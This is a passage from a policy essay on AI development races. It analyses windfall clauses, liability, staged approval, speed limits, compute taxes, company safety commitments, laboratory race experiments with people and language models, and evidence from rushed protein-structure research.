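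Some supporters of open models accept this risk because they fear proprietary AI more. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considers the short-term dangers of proprietary AI much greater than any imagined catastrophe from the misuse of open models. His main concern is that a few companies will control the systems through which people get their information. This concern is a reason to want some good open models, but it doesn't require developers to publish the weights of the most dangerous ones.

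How much danger a release adds depends on what is already public. When OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, Alibaba had already released an open model that scored 146 on Epoch's index, five points more than gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI's release therefore probably gave attackers few new abilities, but it can also have done little to help rivals catch up. To substantially lower the reward for being first, a release would have to give rivals something they could not already get, and attackers would get it too.

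Permanence also has an advantage, because rivals can rely on having weights that a developer cannot take back, whereas they have to trust a promise of future access. Bostrom's point about reversible openness applies here, since a developer that can withdraw its model for safety reasons can also withdraw it for commercial ones. An independent body could hold the power to withdraw the model instead, but rivals would have to trust its decisions.

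The objection is weaker for capability findings. A developer cannot take those back either, but anyone who wants to misuse a training method still needs the chips, data and skill to train a model. Well-funded companies and governments have these, so publishing the method may help them much more than it helps a small criminal group. Publishing could still be dangerous if one of those governments is a hostile rival.

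A developer could also run a model on its own computers for some months before publishing the weights. Suppose a model has a serious fault, and each month of supervised use has a 20 percent chance of revealing it. The chance that nobody has found the fault is 41 percent after four months and 7 percent after a year. But waiting a year also means the developer has the model to itself for that year.

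## Regulation and shared standards

Governments and companies can also change the race without making anyone publish research. They can divide the winner's profits, which lowers the reward for being first. They can also make rushing more expensive or set limits that every developer must meet. These policies mostly leave the reward in place and aim to stop developers from rushing to get it. All three approaches depend on the fourth premise, that policy can reach every developer that matters to the outcome.

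### Giving away the winnings

A windfall clause is a promise by AI developers to donate much of any extremely large profits to good causes. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the idea in 2020 as a way to spread the benefits of AI. Bova and colleagues add it to the model from *Racing to the precipice* and find that it can also make the race safer.

Let τ be the share of the prize that the winner gives away. Let *w* measure how little developers care about the donation, from 0 (a donated dollar is as good as a dollar kept) to 1 (a donated dollar is worthless to them). If the winner's system is safe, the payoffs are

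Winner: 1 − τ*w*

Loser: (1 − τ)(1 − *e*) + τ(1 − *w*)

where *e* is enmity. The winner and the loser value the donation equally, so they differ only over the part that the winner keeps. As a fraction of the winner's payoff, the gap between them is now

*e*(1 − τ)/(1 − τ*w*).

This replaces *e* in the formula for the leader's safety, Δ/*e*. The table shows the results for a lead of 0.2, an enmity of 1, a prize of 100 and developers that value a donated dollar at 80 cents.

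| Share given away | Enmity under the clause | Leader's safety | Leader expects | Runner-up expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.2 | 20 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.56 | 0.36 | 32 | 14 |
| 83% | 0.2 | 1 | 83 | 67 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 80 | 80 |

The leader gains by pledging away five-sixths of the prize, because without the pledge a disaster would destroy the prize four times out of five. This is the smallest pledge that brings complete safety in this example, and Bova and colleagues show that the leader would choose it.

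The clause works only if developers care where the money goes. If donations are worthless to them, *w* is 1 and the fraction above equals *e* again. The clause then only shrinks the prize, which makes nobody safer in this model. A tax on AI profits would fail for the same reason if developers placed no value on what the government did with the money. But they don't have to care much, since the leader in the table would gain from a pledge that brings complete safety even if it valued a donated dollar at only 17 cents.

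Developers might also sign before they know who is ahead. To guarantee safety, they would have to pledge everything, because the race could turn out to be level. In a level race, any remaining gap between winning and losing leads both sides to undercut each other on safety. In one of Bova and colleagues' examples, with an enmity of 0.5, two companies would accept a full pledge if a donated dollar was worth at least 58 cents to them, and five companies would accept at 33 cents. Developers are more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous because they have less to lose by changing it.

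Bova and colleagues assume that the clause takes effect only once every competitor has joined. This stops a company from staying out while the others pay for its safety, but it lets any company block the clause. Unanimity may be unnecessary when the leader is known. If only the leader in the table pledged 83 percent, the same reasoning gives a safety level of 0.6, and the leader would expect 50 instead of 20. A pledge by the runner-up alone would have no effect.

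A harder problem is making sure the winner pays. Bova and colleagues find that companies seldom want to abandon the clause after learning who is ahead, but the winner has a stronger temptation to abandon it once the race is over. In the 83 percent row, a winner that broke its promise would keep 100 instead of 83. O'Keefe and colleagues worried that such a company might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. If rivals expect the winner to keep everything, they will race as if there were no clause.

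The clause also covers only enormous profits. It could reduce the pressure in a race for a decisive lead, but it would not change the incentive for a company to skip a month of testing to protect this quarter's sales.

### Charging developers for harm

Liability makes careless developers pay for the damage they cause, without lowering the reward for being first. Although nobody can collect damages after the worst disasters, Tan argues that liability could still prevent some of them. A developer about to release a misaligned system can't tell whether the failure would be survivable or total, since both would have the same cause. The threat of paying for a survivable failure therefore discourages a release that might cause a total one.

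The charge has to be larger to make up for cases where nobody can sue. In the earlier example from Tan's model, a liability of 160 for an unsafe deployment cancelled the advantage of going first. If nobody can sue after one failure in ten, the figure rises to 178, and if nobody can sue after half of them, it rises to 320. A safe system is worth only 50 in that example, so the developer could not pay the charge from its winnings. Insurance could cover the difference in principle, but *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) points out that major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI from the liabilities they cover for companies.

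Guerreiro and colleagues also find that charging for harm fails when developers and regulators disagree about the danger. For example, a system might earn its developer 50, while the regulator expects it to do 100 of damage and the developer expects only 20. If the developer has to pay for whatever damage occurs, it expects to pay 20, so it releases the system. Charging three times the damage would prevent the release, but it would also stop a system worth 50 that everyone agrees will do 20 of damage. The regulator could set the right charge for each developer if it knew what each one believed, but developers would have reason to hide their beliefs.

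### Approval before release

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend approval in two stages. The regulator first decides whether the developer may release its system at once or must try it on a limited group of users. After a trial, the regulator uses the results to decide whether the developer may release the system widely or must withdraw it. In their model, this produces the best outcome for society without the regulator needing to know what the developer believes.

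Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a larger trial is more likely to produce useful information. In their model, a trial with *m* users does so with probability (*m*/*κ*)^*α*, where *κ* is the number of users that would guarantee it and *α* is less than 1. If *κ* is 10,000 and *α* is one half, a trial with 100 users is informative 10 percent of the time, and one with 2,500 users half the time.

Limited trials already exist in other industries. In 2015, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority began letting firms test new products on limited numbers of customers, and more than 50 regulators have since copied the idea. AI companies sometimes run such trials voluntarily. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a restricted group access to its Claude Mythos model to learn about the risks before a wider release.

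The case for approval depends on how the approval process works. An earlier version of the paper, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023), found that neither approval nor mandatory testing was enough alone. It favored combining mandatory tests with liability when tests are cheap. In the race model by Han and colleagues, strict rules can also reduce useful innovation where the danger is low.

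Both versions leave out rivals. The 2026 model has a single developer, so it can't show directly how approval affects a race. If the regulator requires a three-month trial, developers have no incentive to skip it, because skipping it can't get them to market sooner. But a developer can still reach the market first by building its system faster and applying earlier, so the first-mover payoff still rewards rushing any work the regulator doesn't check.

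### Pioneers in medical devices

Approval can also change the payoff from being first, because regulators find unfamiliar products harder to judge. Ariel Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) studied how long American regulators took to approve high-risk medical devices. The first company to bring a new kind of device to market waited 7.2 months (34 percent) longer than the companies that followed. These figures imply about 28 months for a pioneer and 21 for a follower. A rival that applied on the day the pioneer won approval would therefore arrive 21 months later, instead of 28 if it had faced the same delay.

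The extra wait reduced the reward for going first and seems to have affected which companies did. Stern found that small companies were less likely to be pioneers, which fits the idea that they could least afford the delay. She estimated that the delay accounted for at least 7 percent of the total cost of bringing such a device to market. Similar approval rules for AI might leave the first release of each new kind of system to the richest companies, whether or not they were the most careful.

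Pioneers' delay in winning approval had little to do with how novel the technology was, but it shrank considerably when the regulator published objective guidelines. Published standards can therefore restore part of the first-mover payoff. For a government that wanted to discourage rushing, publishing them would weaken the delay as a deterrent, but it would also remove a reason for every company to wait for another to go first. Medical devices are an imperfect guide, since earlier studies of drugs found that pioneers won approval faster. Stern's study measures delay and market entry, not safety.

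### Safety rules without a speed limit

Many proposals would require all developers to do more safety work but let them choose their own speed. Gan tests this kind of requirement in the race between three labs. The table compares it with shared rules on speed.

| Rule for all three labs | Computing power for safety | Computing power for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
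| No rule | 5% | 50% | 75% |
| Higher safety share | 10% | 59% | 67.5% |
| Much higher safety share | 25% | 75% | 53.6% |
| Speed limit that delays arrival by at most a year | 5% | 7.7% | 47% |
| Speed limit with no deadline | 5% | 0.06% | 6% |

In Gan's model, spending five times as much on safety makes the labs learn about 1.6 times as fast. By Gan's formulas, the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 46 percent if the labs kept half of their computing power in capability research. But the reward for arriving first is unchanged, so the labs again respond to safer technology by speeding up, which cancels about a quarter of the improvement.

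The labs in the third row put everything that isn't reserved for safety into capability research, leaving nothing for their customers. This is possible only because Gan's labs earn nothing from customers during the race. Real companies need that revenue, so they would probably respond less strongly to the same duty.

Even with the faster race, the duty cuts risk by more than 21 percentage points, so it would be well worth having if a speed limit were impossible. In the table, a modest speed limit reduces risk slightly more without any extra safety work. Combining a 25 percent safety share with the best common speed would lower the chance of catastrophe to 4.1 percent, with most of the reduction coming from the speed limit.

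### The price of computing power

A government could influence speed indirectly by taxing or subsidizing computing power. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Performance is

*p* = *BXₚ*^*β*,

and the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster are

*s* = *AXₛ*^*α* / *p*^*θ*.

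Here *Xₚ* and *Xₛ* are the computing power used for performance and safety, and *A* and *B* measure how productive each kind of work is. The exponents *α* and *β* show how quickly results grow with computing power. A high *θ* means that more capable systems are much harder to make safe.

If a developer buys *c* times as much computing power and divides it in the same way, *s* is multiplied by *c*^(*α* − *θβ*). For example, if *α* and *β* are both one half and the odds of avoiding a disaster start at 9 to 1, doubling the computing power worsens the odds to 7.6 to 1 when *θ* is 1.5, but improves them to 10.7 to 1 when *θ* is 0.5. Jensen and colleagues find that among identical developers, more expensive computing power makes a disaster less likely only when *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*. A tax on chips would therefore make a disaster less likely if danger grew quickly with capability, and more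 likely if extra computing power was more useful for safety.

Nobody has a reliable estimate of *θ* for advanced AI. Jensen and colleagues note that researchers know far less about how safety improves with computing power than about how performance does. They checked their results by solving the model for many sets of values but did not prove them in general.

A small subsidy for a single developer may increase the danger, but a large enough one makes a disaster very unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the favored developer can spend freely on safety. This result depends on the developer wanting performance only in order to win, and is no longer certain if it also values faster progress for its own sake.

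Jensen and colleagues find that subsidizing the more cautious developer usually works if its rival thinks safety is extremely easy and only the winner can cause a disaster. When the developers differ only a little, the subsidy often backfires, because the less cautious rival may cut corners to keep up and the cautious developer may be unable to make up for it. In some cases it is safer to subsidize the less cautious developer, since a comfortable lead removes its reason to rush. These subsidies change the size of the lead but not the reward for being first, so a policy of helping laggards could easily have the opposite of its intended effect.

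### When a weak rule lowers safety

A minimum standard can make a product less safe than no standard would. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies two companies that share the revenue from a product. One makes a general-purpose AI model, and the other then adapts it for a particular use, such as health care.

A simple example shows how the rule backfires. Each point of safety earns the companies 2 each, and a company that adds *x* points pays *x*²/10. Without regulation, each company adds 10 points, so the product has 20 and each earns 30 after costs. If a regulator requires the second company to sell a product with at least 16 points, the first can add nothing and leave the second to add all 16. The first then earns 32 instead of 30, so it adds nothing, and the product's safety falls from 20 points to 16.

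Laufer and colleagues find that this happens only when the required level is no higher than what the companies would have reached without a rule. A better rule would bind both companies. In the example, requiring 15 points from the first company and 30 from the finished product raises safety by half and each company's earnings from 30 to 37.5. Without such a rule, each company would like the other to do more but cannot rely on it.

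Although the companies in this model are supply-chain partners rather than rivals, it still gives reason to avoid rules that cover only the uses of AI. Those rules would leave frontier developers with the same first-mover payoff, and could give them an excuse to pass their safety work to their customers.

### One careful developer

A developer could also slow down alone and hope that its rivals follow, but Gan finds that this achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three labs cuts capability research to 0.06 percent of its computing power, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about 27 percent of the reduction a common rule would bring.

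According to Gan's formulas, the careful lab's expected payoff falls by about a fifth with this improvement, while each rival's more than doubles. If all three labs slowed down together, each would get more than three times its expected payoff in the original race.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a firm that can commit to slower and safer work. In their model, according to UChicago Harris, rivals should respond to a credible promise by slowing down too, and all the firms can end up better off. If the firm could quietly speed up again, its rivals would have no reason to slow down.

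In Gan's model, how rivals respond when one lab holds back slightly depends on the size of the prize and the number of labs. Each rival becomes more likely to win, so it has more to lose in a disaster, which encourages caution. But its chance of winning also moves closer to even, where a head start changes its odds most, and this encourages speed. With *N* labs, the rivals slow down only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times as large as the business each lab keeps whether or not it wins. Any prize is large enough with two labs, but the prize must be more than three times that business with three labs and more than eight times with four.

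Gan's three labs are exactly at this limit, so if one lab shows a little restraint, the others ignore it, and they respond only to a large step back. A policy that made the prize smaller would weaken the race overall, but it could also lead rivals to speed up slightly when one lab shows a little restraint. Sharing the prize and relying on a careful leader to set an example may therefore work poorly together.

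### What the companies have promised

Companies' own policies often make their restraint depend on what their rivals do. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company dropped this promise when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, and that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the company may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, and it must announce the adjustment publicly.

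Such conditions make sense in a race, because a longer lead leaves more room for safety and a developer's threat to match a rival's carelessness may discourage it. But they also let one developer's lapse lower the standard for all. Anthropic's condition is hard to meet in a market where leads are usually short.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace of progress and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match it, the news agency ANI reported. Neither promise limits the speed of development. The two companies left that for a joint agreement. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry did not need to slow down, according to ETV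 Bharat.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. Gan describes its four layers: internal controls on dangerous capabilities, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The accord has no penalties, and the companies left open whether these steps should later become law. In Gan's model, audits that led to more safety work would have the same limited effect as the higher safety shares above, even if the four layers became law. Gizmodo reported that President Trump chose Jay Clayton in early October to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", but Gan's November analysis still treats the accord as voluntary and without provisions on speed.

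Gan's model doesn't cover how well the audits would work, and the accord doesn't require companies to publish the results. OpenAI held back alone when it withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra, but a fault in its own model is a much stronger reason to wait than a general wish for a slower race.

### Agreements between competitors

Competition law makes it risky for companies to agree on a slower pace, because an agreement to delay better products could look like a cartel even if its purpose is safety. In the United States, the Department of Justice judges qualifying joint ventures and work on shared standards under a "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. Gan thinks there is a case for treating safety standards and limits on research speed differently from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless.

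Customers could gain or lose from such an agreement. Labs that did less capability research would have more computing power for serving current models, which might make those models cheaper, but better ones would arrive later. Gan's model doesn't include prices, so it can't show which effect is larger. The law firm Crowell & Moring, whose analysis Gan cites, says even the accord may raise antitrust concerns because the signatories plan to meet regularly to set standards. A speed limit set by law would avoid much of the antitrust problem, since the companies would not be making the agreement themselves.

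### Developers outside the rule

A national law cannot bind foreign developers, and Jensen and colleagues warn that governments may regulate too little in order to outcompete other countries. How much a developer outside the rules matters depends on whether another developer is still racing against it. The table extends Gan's calculations to a rule that covers only some of the three labs. The figures for two restrained labs are approximate and come from the same formulas.

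| Labs held to the slow pace | Capability research by the other labs | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% |
| One | 35% | 57% |
| Two | About 4% | About 17% |
| All three | – | 6% |

If only one of three labs slows down, the other two are still competing with each other. Once two slow down, the third has a long lead and little reason to rush, so it slows down too. A rule that misses one lab could therefore achieve most of what a rule covering all three would, which makes the fourth premise seem less demanding.

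But the outsider would win the prize about 86 percent of the time, and few governments would accept that if the outsider were a hostile rival. The outsider also slows down only because it takes the danger seriously; if it kept its original pace, the chance of catastrophe would be about 39 percent. In Polborn's model, a rule that did not cover the boldest developer would not improve safety.

Countries might instead persuade an outsider to leave the race. Jensen and colleagues describe a proposal by Stafford and Trager, based on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the leader shares some of its technology with a laggard that agrees to stop competing. The leader gains only if it is far enough ahead. By Epoch AI's measure, the Chinese model Kimi K3 was just over four months behind the American frontier in July 2026, so the United States and China may have little time left to make such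 a bargain, or may already be too late.

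## Evidence from experiments and from races in science

Models of AI races usually assume that developers work out which choice benefits them most and then make it. Real people may misjudge the danger, copy a rival or want to win for its own sake. The closest tests of how they behave are laboratory experiments in which participants race for a few pounds, and races between scientists to publish a discovery first, where much more is at stake.

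### A laboratory race between two companies

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han turned the theoretical race by Han and colleagues into a game for paid volunteers recruited online. The main analysis in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* covers 338 people. Each ran an imaginary company and raced against one other participant. In every round, a safe choice moved the company forward one step and an unsafe choice moved it 1.5 steps. The unsafe choice also earned 1.4 units more in that round, whatever the rival did. Races lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

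The company that had gone further won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, or split it if there was a tie. The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The loser kept its small earnings from each round and faced no risk of a setback.

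Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses before collecting data. They expected people to make safer choices when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected willingness to gamble in a separate task to predict how people raced. The results supported neither hypothesis. Participants in both risk groups made unsafe choices about 56 percent of the time.

The group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, which Domingos and Han added later, made unsafe choices 64 percent of the time. The difference between the groups is small and only just statistically significant. The groups weren't fully comparable, since 69 percent of the low-risk group came from South Africa, compared with 23 and 43 percent of the other two. Once Domingos and Han controlled for nationality and other characteristics, they could no longer distinguish the effect of the risk level from chance.

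One reason for the weak response may be that a single unsafe choice added little risk but could win the race. In a nine-round race against a rival that is always safe, a player that is also always safe earns 9 from the rounds and 50 from half the prize, or 59 in total. A player that makes one unsafe choice wins the whole prize. Even when the maximum risk is 90 percent, one unsafe choice in nine brings only a 10 percent risk of a setback, so the player can expect to earn about 99.

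Domingos and Han didn't vary the prize, so their experiment can't show the effect of a smaller first-mover payoff. A later version could test this. If the winner got 55 and the loser 45, the single unsafe choice in this example would earn 58.9, slightly less than the 59 from staying level.

The clearest other pattern Domingos and Han found was that people copied each other. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just made one. There is weaker evidence for the finding in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people less careful. When both players had just been safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about a quarter lower for each step a player was ahead. This estimate was barely significant, and it was not significant without controlling for first-round choices. After a player's own unsafe choice, the estimate was in the opposite direction. Domingos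 and Han had not planned these analyses in advance, and they caution that the patterns don't prove that one move caused the next.

The copying fits the idea that developers hold back when they see their rivals holding back. But participants saw every move their rival made, while AI companies see little of each other's safety work. Players also lost nothing when their rival had a setback. If a setback had hurt both players, people might have been more careful, or they might have rushed because their rival could ruin them anyway. Two volunteers with £2 at stake may also behave quite differently from executives who answer to investors.

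### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models in the same two-player race, again with a fixed prize. The table shows how often each model made an unsafe choice in the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
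| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to that of people, but it didn't play like them. The rival's last move was by far the best predictor of a person's next move, but it was a poor predictor of GPT-5.4-nano's. People also varied much more than most of the models, which kept to a narrow range. Some people were almost always safe and others almost always unsafe. When Pham and colleagues sorted the races into 11 common patterns, all 11 appeared among the human players, but three patterns covered 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's races.

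Some models responded much more strongly to the level of risk than people did. Claude Opus 5 made unsafe choices in almost every round when the maximum risk was 10 percent and in almost none when it was 90 percent.

It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail on a small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. Each model's share of unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points when the instructions described the company's executive as highly tolerant of risk instead of highly averse to it. Among people, measured risk tolerance had almost no relation to how they played.

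Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, which bear on the dispute over whether adding a developer makes a race more dangerous. GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. Neither model showed a steady trend, but adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions. Running races between language models would be a cheap way to test different prizes, but the results would be poor evidence about the people who run AI companies because the answers depend so much on the model and the wording.

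### Contests with different prizes

Laboratory tournaments come closer to testing the reward for being first. Domingos and Han reviewed this work, including *Risk-taking tournaments* by Nieken and Sliwka (2010) and *Myopic risk-taking in tournaments* by Eriksen and Kvaløy (2014), and concluded that people often take more risks when a contest is closer to winner-take-all. People also tend to take more risks when they are otherwise unlikely to win.

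A simple example connects the two findings. Suppose a contestant who is behind can take a gamble that costs 15, win or lose, and gives an even chance of finishing first. If first place pays 100 and second pays nothing, staying behind brings nothing and gambling brings 35 on average. If first place pays 60 and second pays 40, staying behind brings 40 and gambling still brings 35. The smaller gap makes gambling the worse choice on average, although the total prize and the cost of the gamble are the same.

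These tournaments support the second premise of the case for a smaller first-mover payoff, that the reward for winning leads people to accept more danger. But a gamble in a tournament usually makes a contestant's score less predictable and hurts nobody else, while an AI company that skips a safety test certainly gains time and may put other people at risk. The tournaments also don't show whether contestants who stop gambling put more effort into anything useful. In the programming contest by Boudreau and Lakhani, the group with the smaller first prize worked fewer hours, though its members could also copy one another.

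Tiokhin and Derex (2019) studied a closer equivalent of safety testing in *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*. Participants gathered data to work out which of several answers was true. They could guess early or collect more data to improve their accuracy. Some earned a reward for every correct guess, while others could lose it to a competitor who guessed first. Those who faced a competitor gathered less data and made more mistakes. Tiokhin and Derex found no clear sign that competition made people work harder.

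That experiment compared competition with no competition, so it didn't test a partial cut in the reward for being first. Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan simulated such a cut in *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help* (2021). In their model, scientists choose how many observations to collect for each study, and the choices that earn the most credit spread through the population. When only the first result on a question earns much credit, studies become smaller and less reliable. Giving more credit for the second result reduces the damage. Making each study harder to start also helps, because a scientist then gains less by rushing through many small ones.

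In both the experiment and the simulation, a careless result is wrong, and the scientist who produced it loses credit. A careless AI developer's product, however, may work well for months before its fault appears. The penalty for rushing would then come later, if at all, so the pressure to rush could be greater than in these studies.

### Rushed protein structures

The best evidence from real careers comes from structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. To find a protein's shape, a biologist grows crystals of it, passes X-rays through them and fits a model of the atoms to the resulting pattern. Extra time on the crystals gives sharper data, and extra time on the model gives a better fit. Teams usually keep their work secret until they publish, so they seldom know how close a rival is.

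Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, study structural biology because, unlike most sciences, it has an objective score for how well each project was done. Scientists deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Hill and Stein combine three of the archive's measures into one index: how detailed the X-ray data are, how well the model of the protein predicts data that the scientist set aside, and how many parts of the modeled protein bend at implausible angles. The archive calculates or checks these figures itself, so scientists can't improve them by exaggerating.

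Speed and competition are harder to measure. Hill and Stein measure speed as the time between the X-ray experiment and the deposit of the finished structure, which leaves out the months or years spent growing crystals. They count a race when one team publishes a structure after another has deposited the same or a very similar one. This leaves out teams that gave up before publishing.

Hill and Stein estimated how important each protein looked before anyone had solved its structure, because they couldn't observe how worried each team was about rivals. They used facts such as the protein's type, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it to predict how often other scientists would cite the result, and they call this prediction the project's potential. In their theory, projects with more potential attract more teams, and each team rushes because it fears that another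 will publish first.

The data fit that account. The table compares projects at the 90th percentile of potential with projects at the 10th, excluding the publicly funded groups discussed below.

| Measure | Low-potential projects | Difference for high-potential projects |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a race | About 6% | 3.8 percentage points higher |
| Time from experiment to deposit | About 1.8 years | 0.2 years shorter |
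| Quality index | – | 0.7 standard deviations lower |

If quality scores follow a bell curve, the average high-potential protein structure is worse than roughly three-quarters of low-potential ones. Scientists thus seem to be less careful with the proteins that matter most to other researchers.

The difference in quality shrinks only to about 0.6 standard deviations when Hill and Stein control for the size of the molecule, which is a good guide to difficulty. This suggests that the difference does not arise mainly because important proteins are harder to solve. It is still about half a standard deviation when they compare projects led by the same scientist, so it is not mainly due to careless scientists choosing important proteins either. In that comparison, though, the difference in speed is no longer statistically significant.

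### Scientists with less to gain from being first

Hill and Stein also compare scientists who face different rewards, which is the closest their data come to showing a change in the reward for being first. Since the early 2000s, publicly funded structural genomics groups have tried to map as many kinds of protein as possible. Their job is to release structures that others can use, and publishing first matters less to them. Only 19 percent of their structures in the sample appeared in a journal article, compared with 83 percent of those from other laboratories.

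Hill and Stein find that quality falls less steeply with potential in these groups than in other laboratories. If it fell only because important proteins are harder, it would fall just as steeply in both. These groups also spend slightly more time on their high-potential projects than on their low-potential ones, whereas other laboratories spend less time on the high-potential ones. This suggests that much of the carelessness comes from the race to be first.

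The genomics groups, however, took only about 0.6 years from experiment to deposit, compared with 1.7 years in other laboratories, partly because they usually released structures without writing a paper. Their structures also scored better on average, though many of their proteins were smaller and simpler. Removing the pressure to be first therefore doesn't have to delay results, if it also removes work that serves mainly to win credit.

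This comparison supports the third premise, that a smaller reward for being first leaves more effort for safety (here, quality). But scientists were not randomly assigned to the two kinds of group. The genomics groups had a different mission and listed nearly twice as many authors per structure on average. These differences could have affected both the average quality of their structures and how they handled important proteins.

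Because the protein data lacked random assignment, Hill and Stein added an experiment. They asked scientists from several fields how they would handle a hypothetical project and randomly varied how competitive it seemed. Scientists who thought the project was very competitive planned to work faster and do fewer quality checks. Answers about a hypothetical project may differ from what people do, but these are consistent with the protein data, which measure real behavior.

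Later teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality by solving the same proteins again, so the main harm from racing was wasted money rather than lasting error. Improving a structure nearly always takes a new experiment, which costs about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971 on improving structures that others had rushed, or between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion if they allow for a wider range of costs per experiment.

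Like these biologists, AI developers have careers, money and reputations at stake, and they can't see how far their rivals have got. The most promising AI projects also attract the most competitors, so developers may rush hardest on the systems with the largest effects. But a poor protein structure does little harm to rival teams, so the biologists did not face a shared hazard. They could also correct their mistakes, while a disaster caused by an AI system might be irreversible. The biologists rushed even though any of their peers could look up a structure's quality score. Customers can't easily tell how carefully a company tested its model, so AI companies may well rush more.

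### What second place is worth

In a companion paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), Hill and Stein measured how much scientists lose by coming second. They identified 1,611 races in which each team had deposited its structure before a rival published. The losing team had almost finished, so the difference between the teams' later outcomes mostly reflects the penalty for coming second. The winner was also hard to predict from the teams' experience or prestige, which makes it less likely that the difference arose because better teams won.

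The losing team's paper received 21 percent fewer citations and was nearly 20 percent less likely to appear in one of the ten leading journals. It still received 44 percent of the two papers' combined citations. The effect on careers lasted longer. Scientists who lost a race received 20 percent fewer citations to their later work, and the drop was 34 percent for those early in their careers.

Reputation affected citations more than order did. When a well-known laboratory finished ahead of a little-known one, it received 65 percent of the pair's citations, and when it finished second, it still received 54 percent. Finishing first therefore raised the well-known laboratory's share by 11 percentage points. Among teams that finished first, well-known laboratories received a share 19 points higher than little-known ones. If customers treat AI companies in the same way, a well-known developer could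 accept a longer delay than a new one.

Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, who expected 59 percent fewer citations after losing a race, nearly three times the real loss. The biologists also put the chance that a rival would publish while their own paper was under review at 27 percent, when it was about 3 percent.

The model in Hill and Stein's protein paper can be used to show how much this pessimism might matter. A scientist who works on a project for *m* years expects

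*e*^(−*rm*) × *PQ*(*m*) × [*πθ*₁ + (1 − *π*)*θ*₂],

where *P* is the project's potential, *Q* is the quality reached, *r* is the discount rate and *π* is the chance of finishing first. The winner receives a fraction *θ*₁ of the project's value and the loser a fraction *θ*₂. Suppose a rival is certainly working on the same protein and started at a random moment within a year before or after. In equilibrium, each scientist then stops when another year of work would raise quality at a rate of

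*r* + (*θ*₁ − *θ*₂)/(*θ*₁ + *θ*₂).

The second term is the pressure from the first-mover payoff. It is zero if both get equal credit and 100 percent a year if the winner takes everything. The table assumes a discount rate of 5 percent and an invented quality curve, *Q* = 1 − *e*^(−*m*), in which each further year removes 63 percent of the remaining faults.

| Credit for second place, relative to first | Time spent on the project | Quality reached |
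|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 49% |
| 41%, as scientists expect | 14 months | 68% |
| 79%, as Hill and Stein measured | 23 months | 86% |
| Equal | 37 months | 95% |

In this example, scientists who believed the measured figure would work nine months longer than those who believed the survey's figure, although the actual rewards would be the same. The example counts only citations to the paper, not effects on careers, so the true reward for second place may be lower than 79 percent. Even so, a policy that lowers the first-mover payoff will slow people down only if they notice the change. AI executives may also overestimate what they would lose by coming second, but no comparable survey shows whether they do.

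Hill and Stein also looked at teams that learned of a rival's publication after their own experiment but before they had deposited a structure. These teams took 1.4 years longer to finish than teams beaten after depositing. They used the time to solve additional structures and study what the protein does, and they often built on the winner's result. Coming second can lead to more thorough work as well as duplicated work.

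### Protecting scientists who come second

Some journals now offer a grace period during which they will still consider a paper after someone else has published the same result. This directly raises the reward for second place and resembles the reform that worked in the simulation by Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan.

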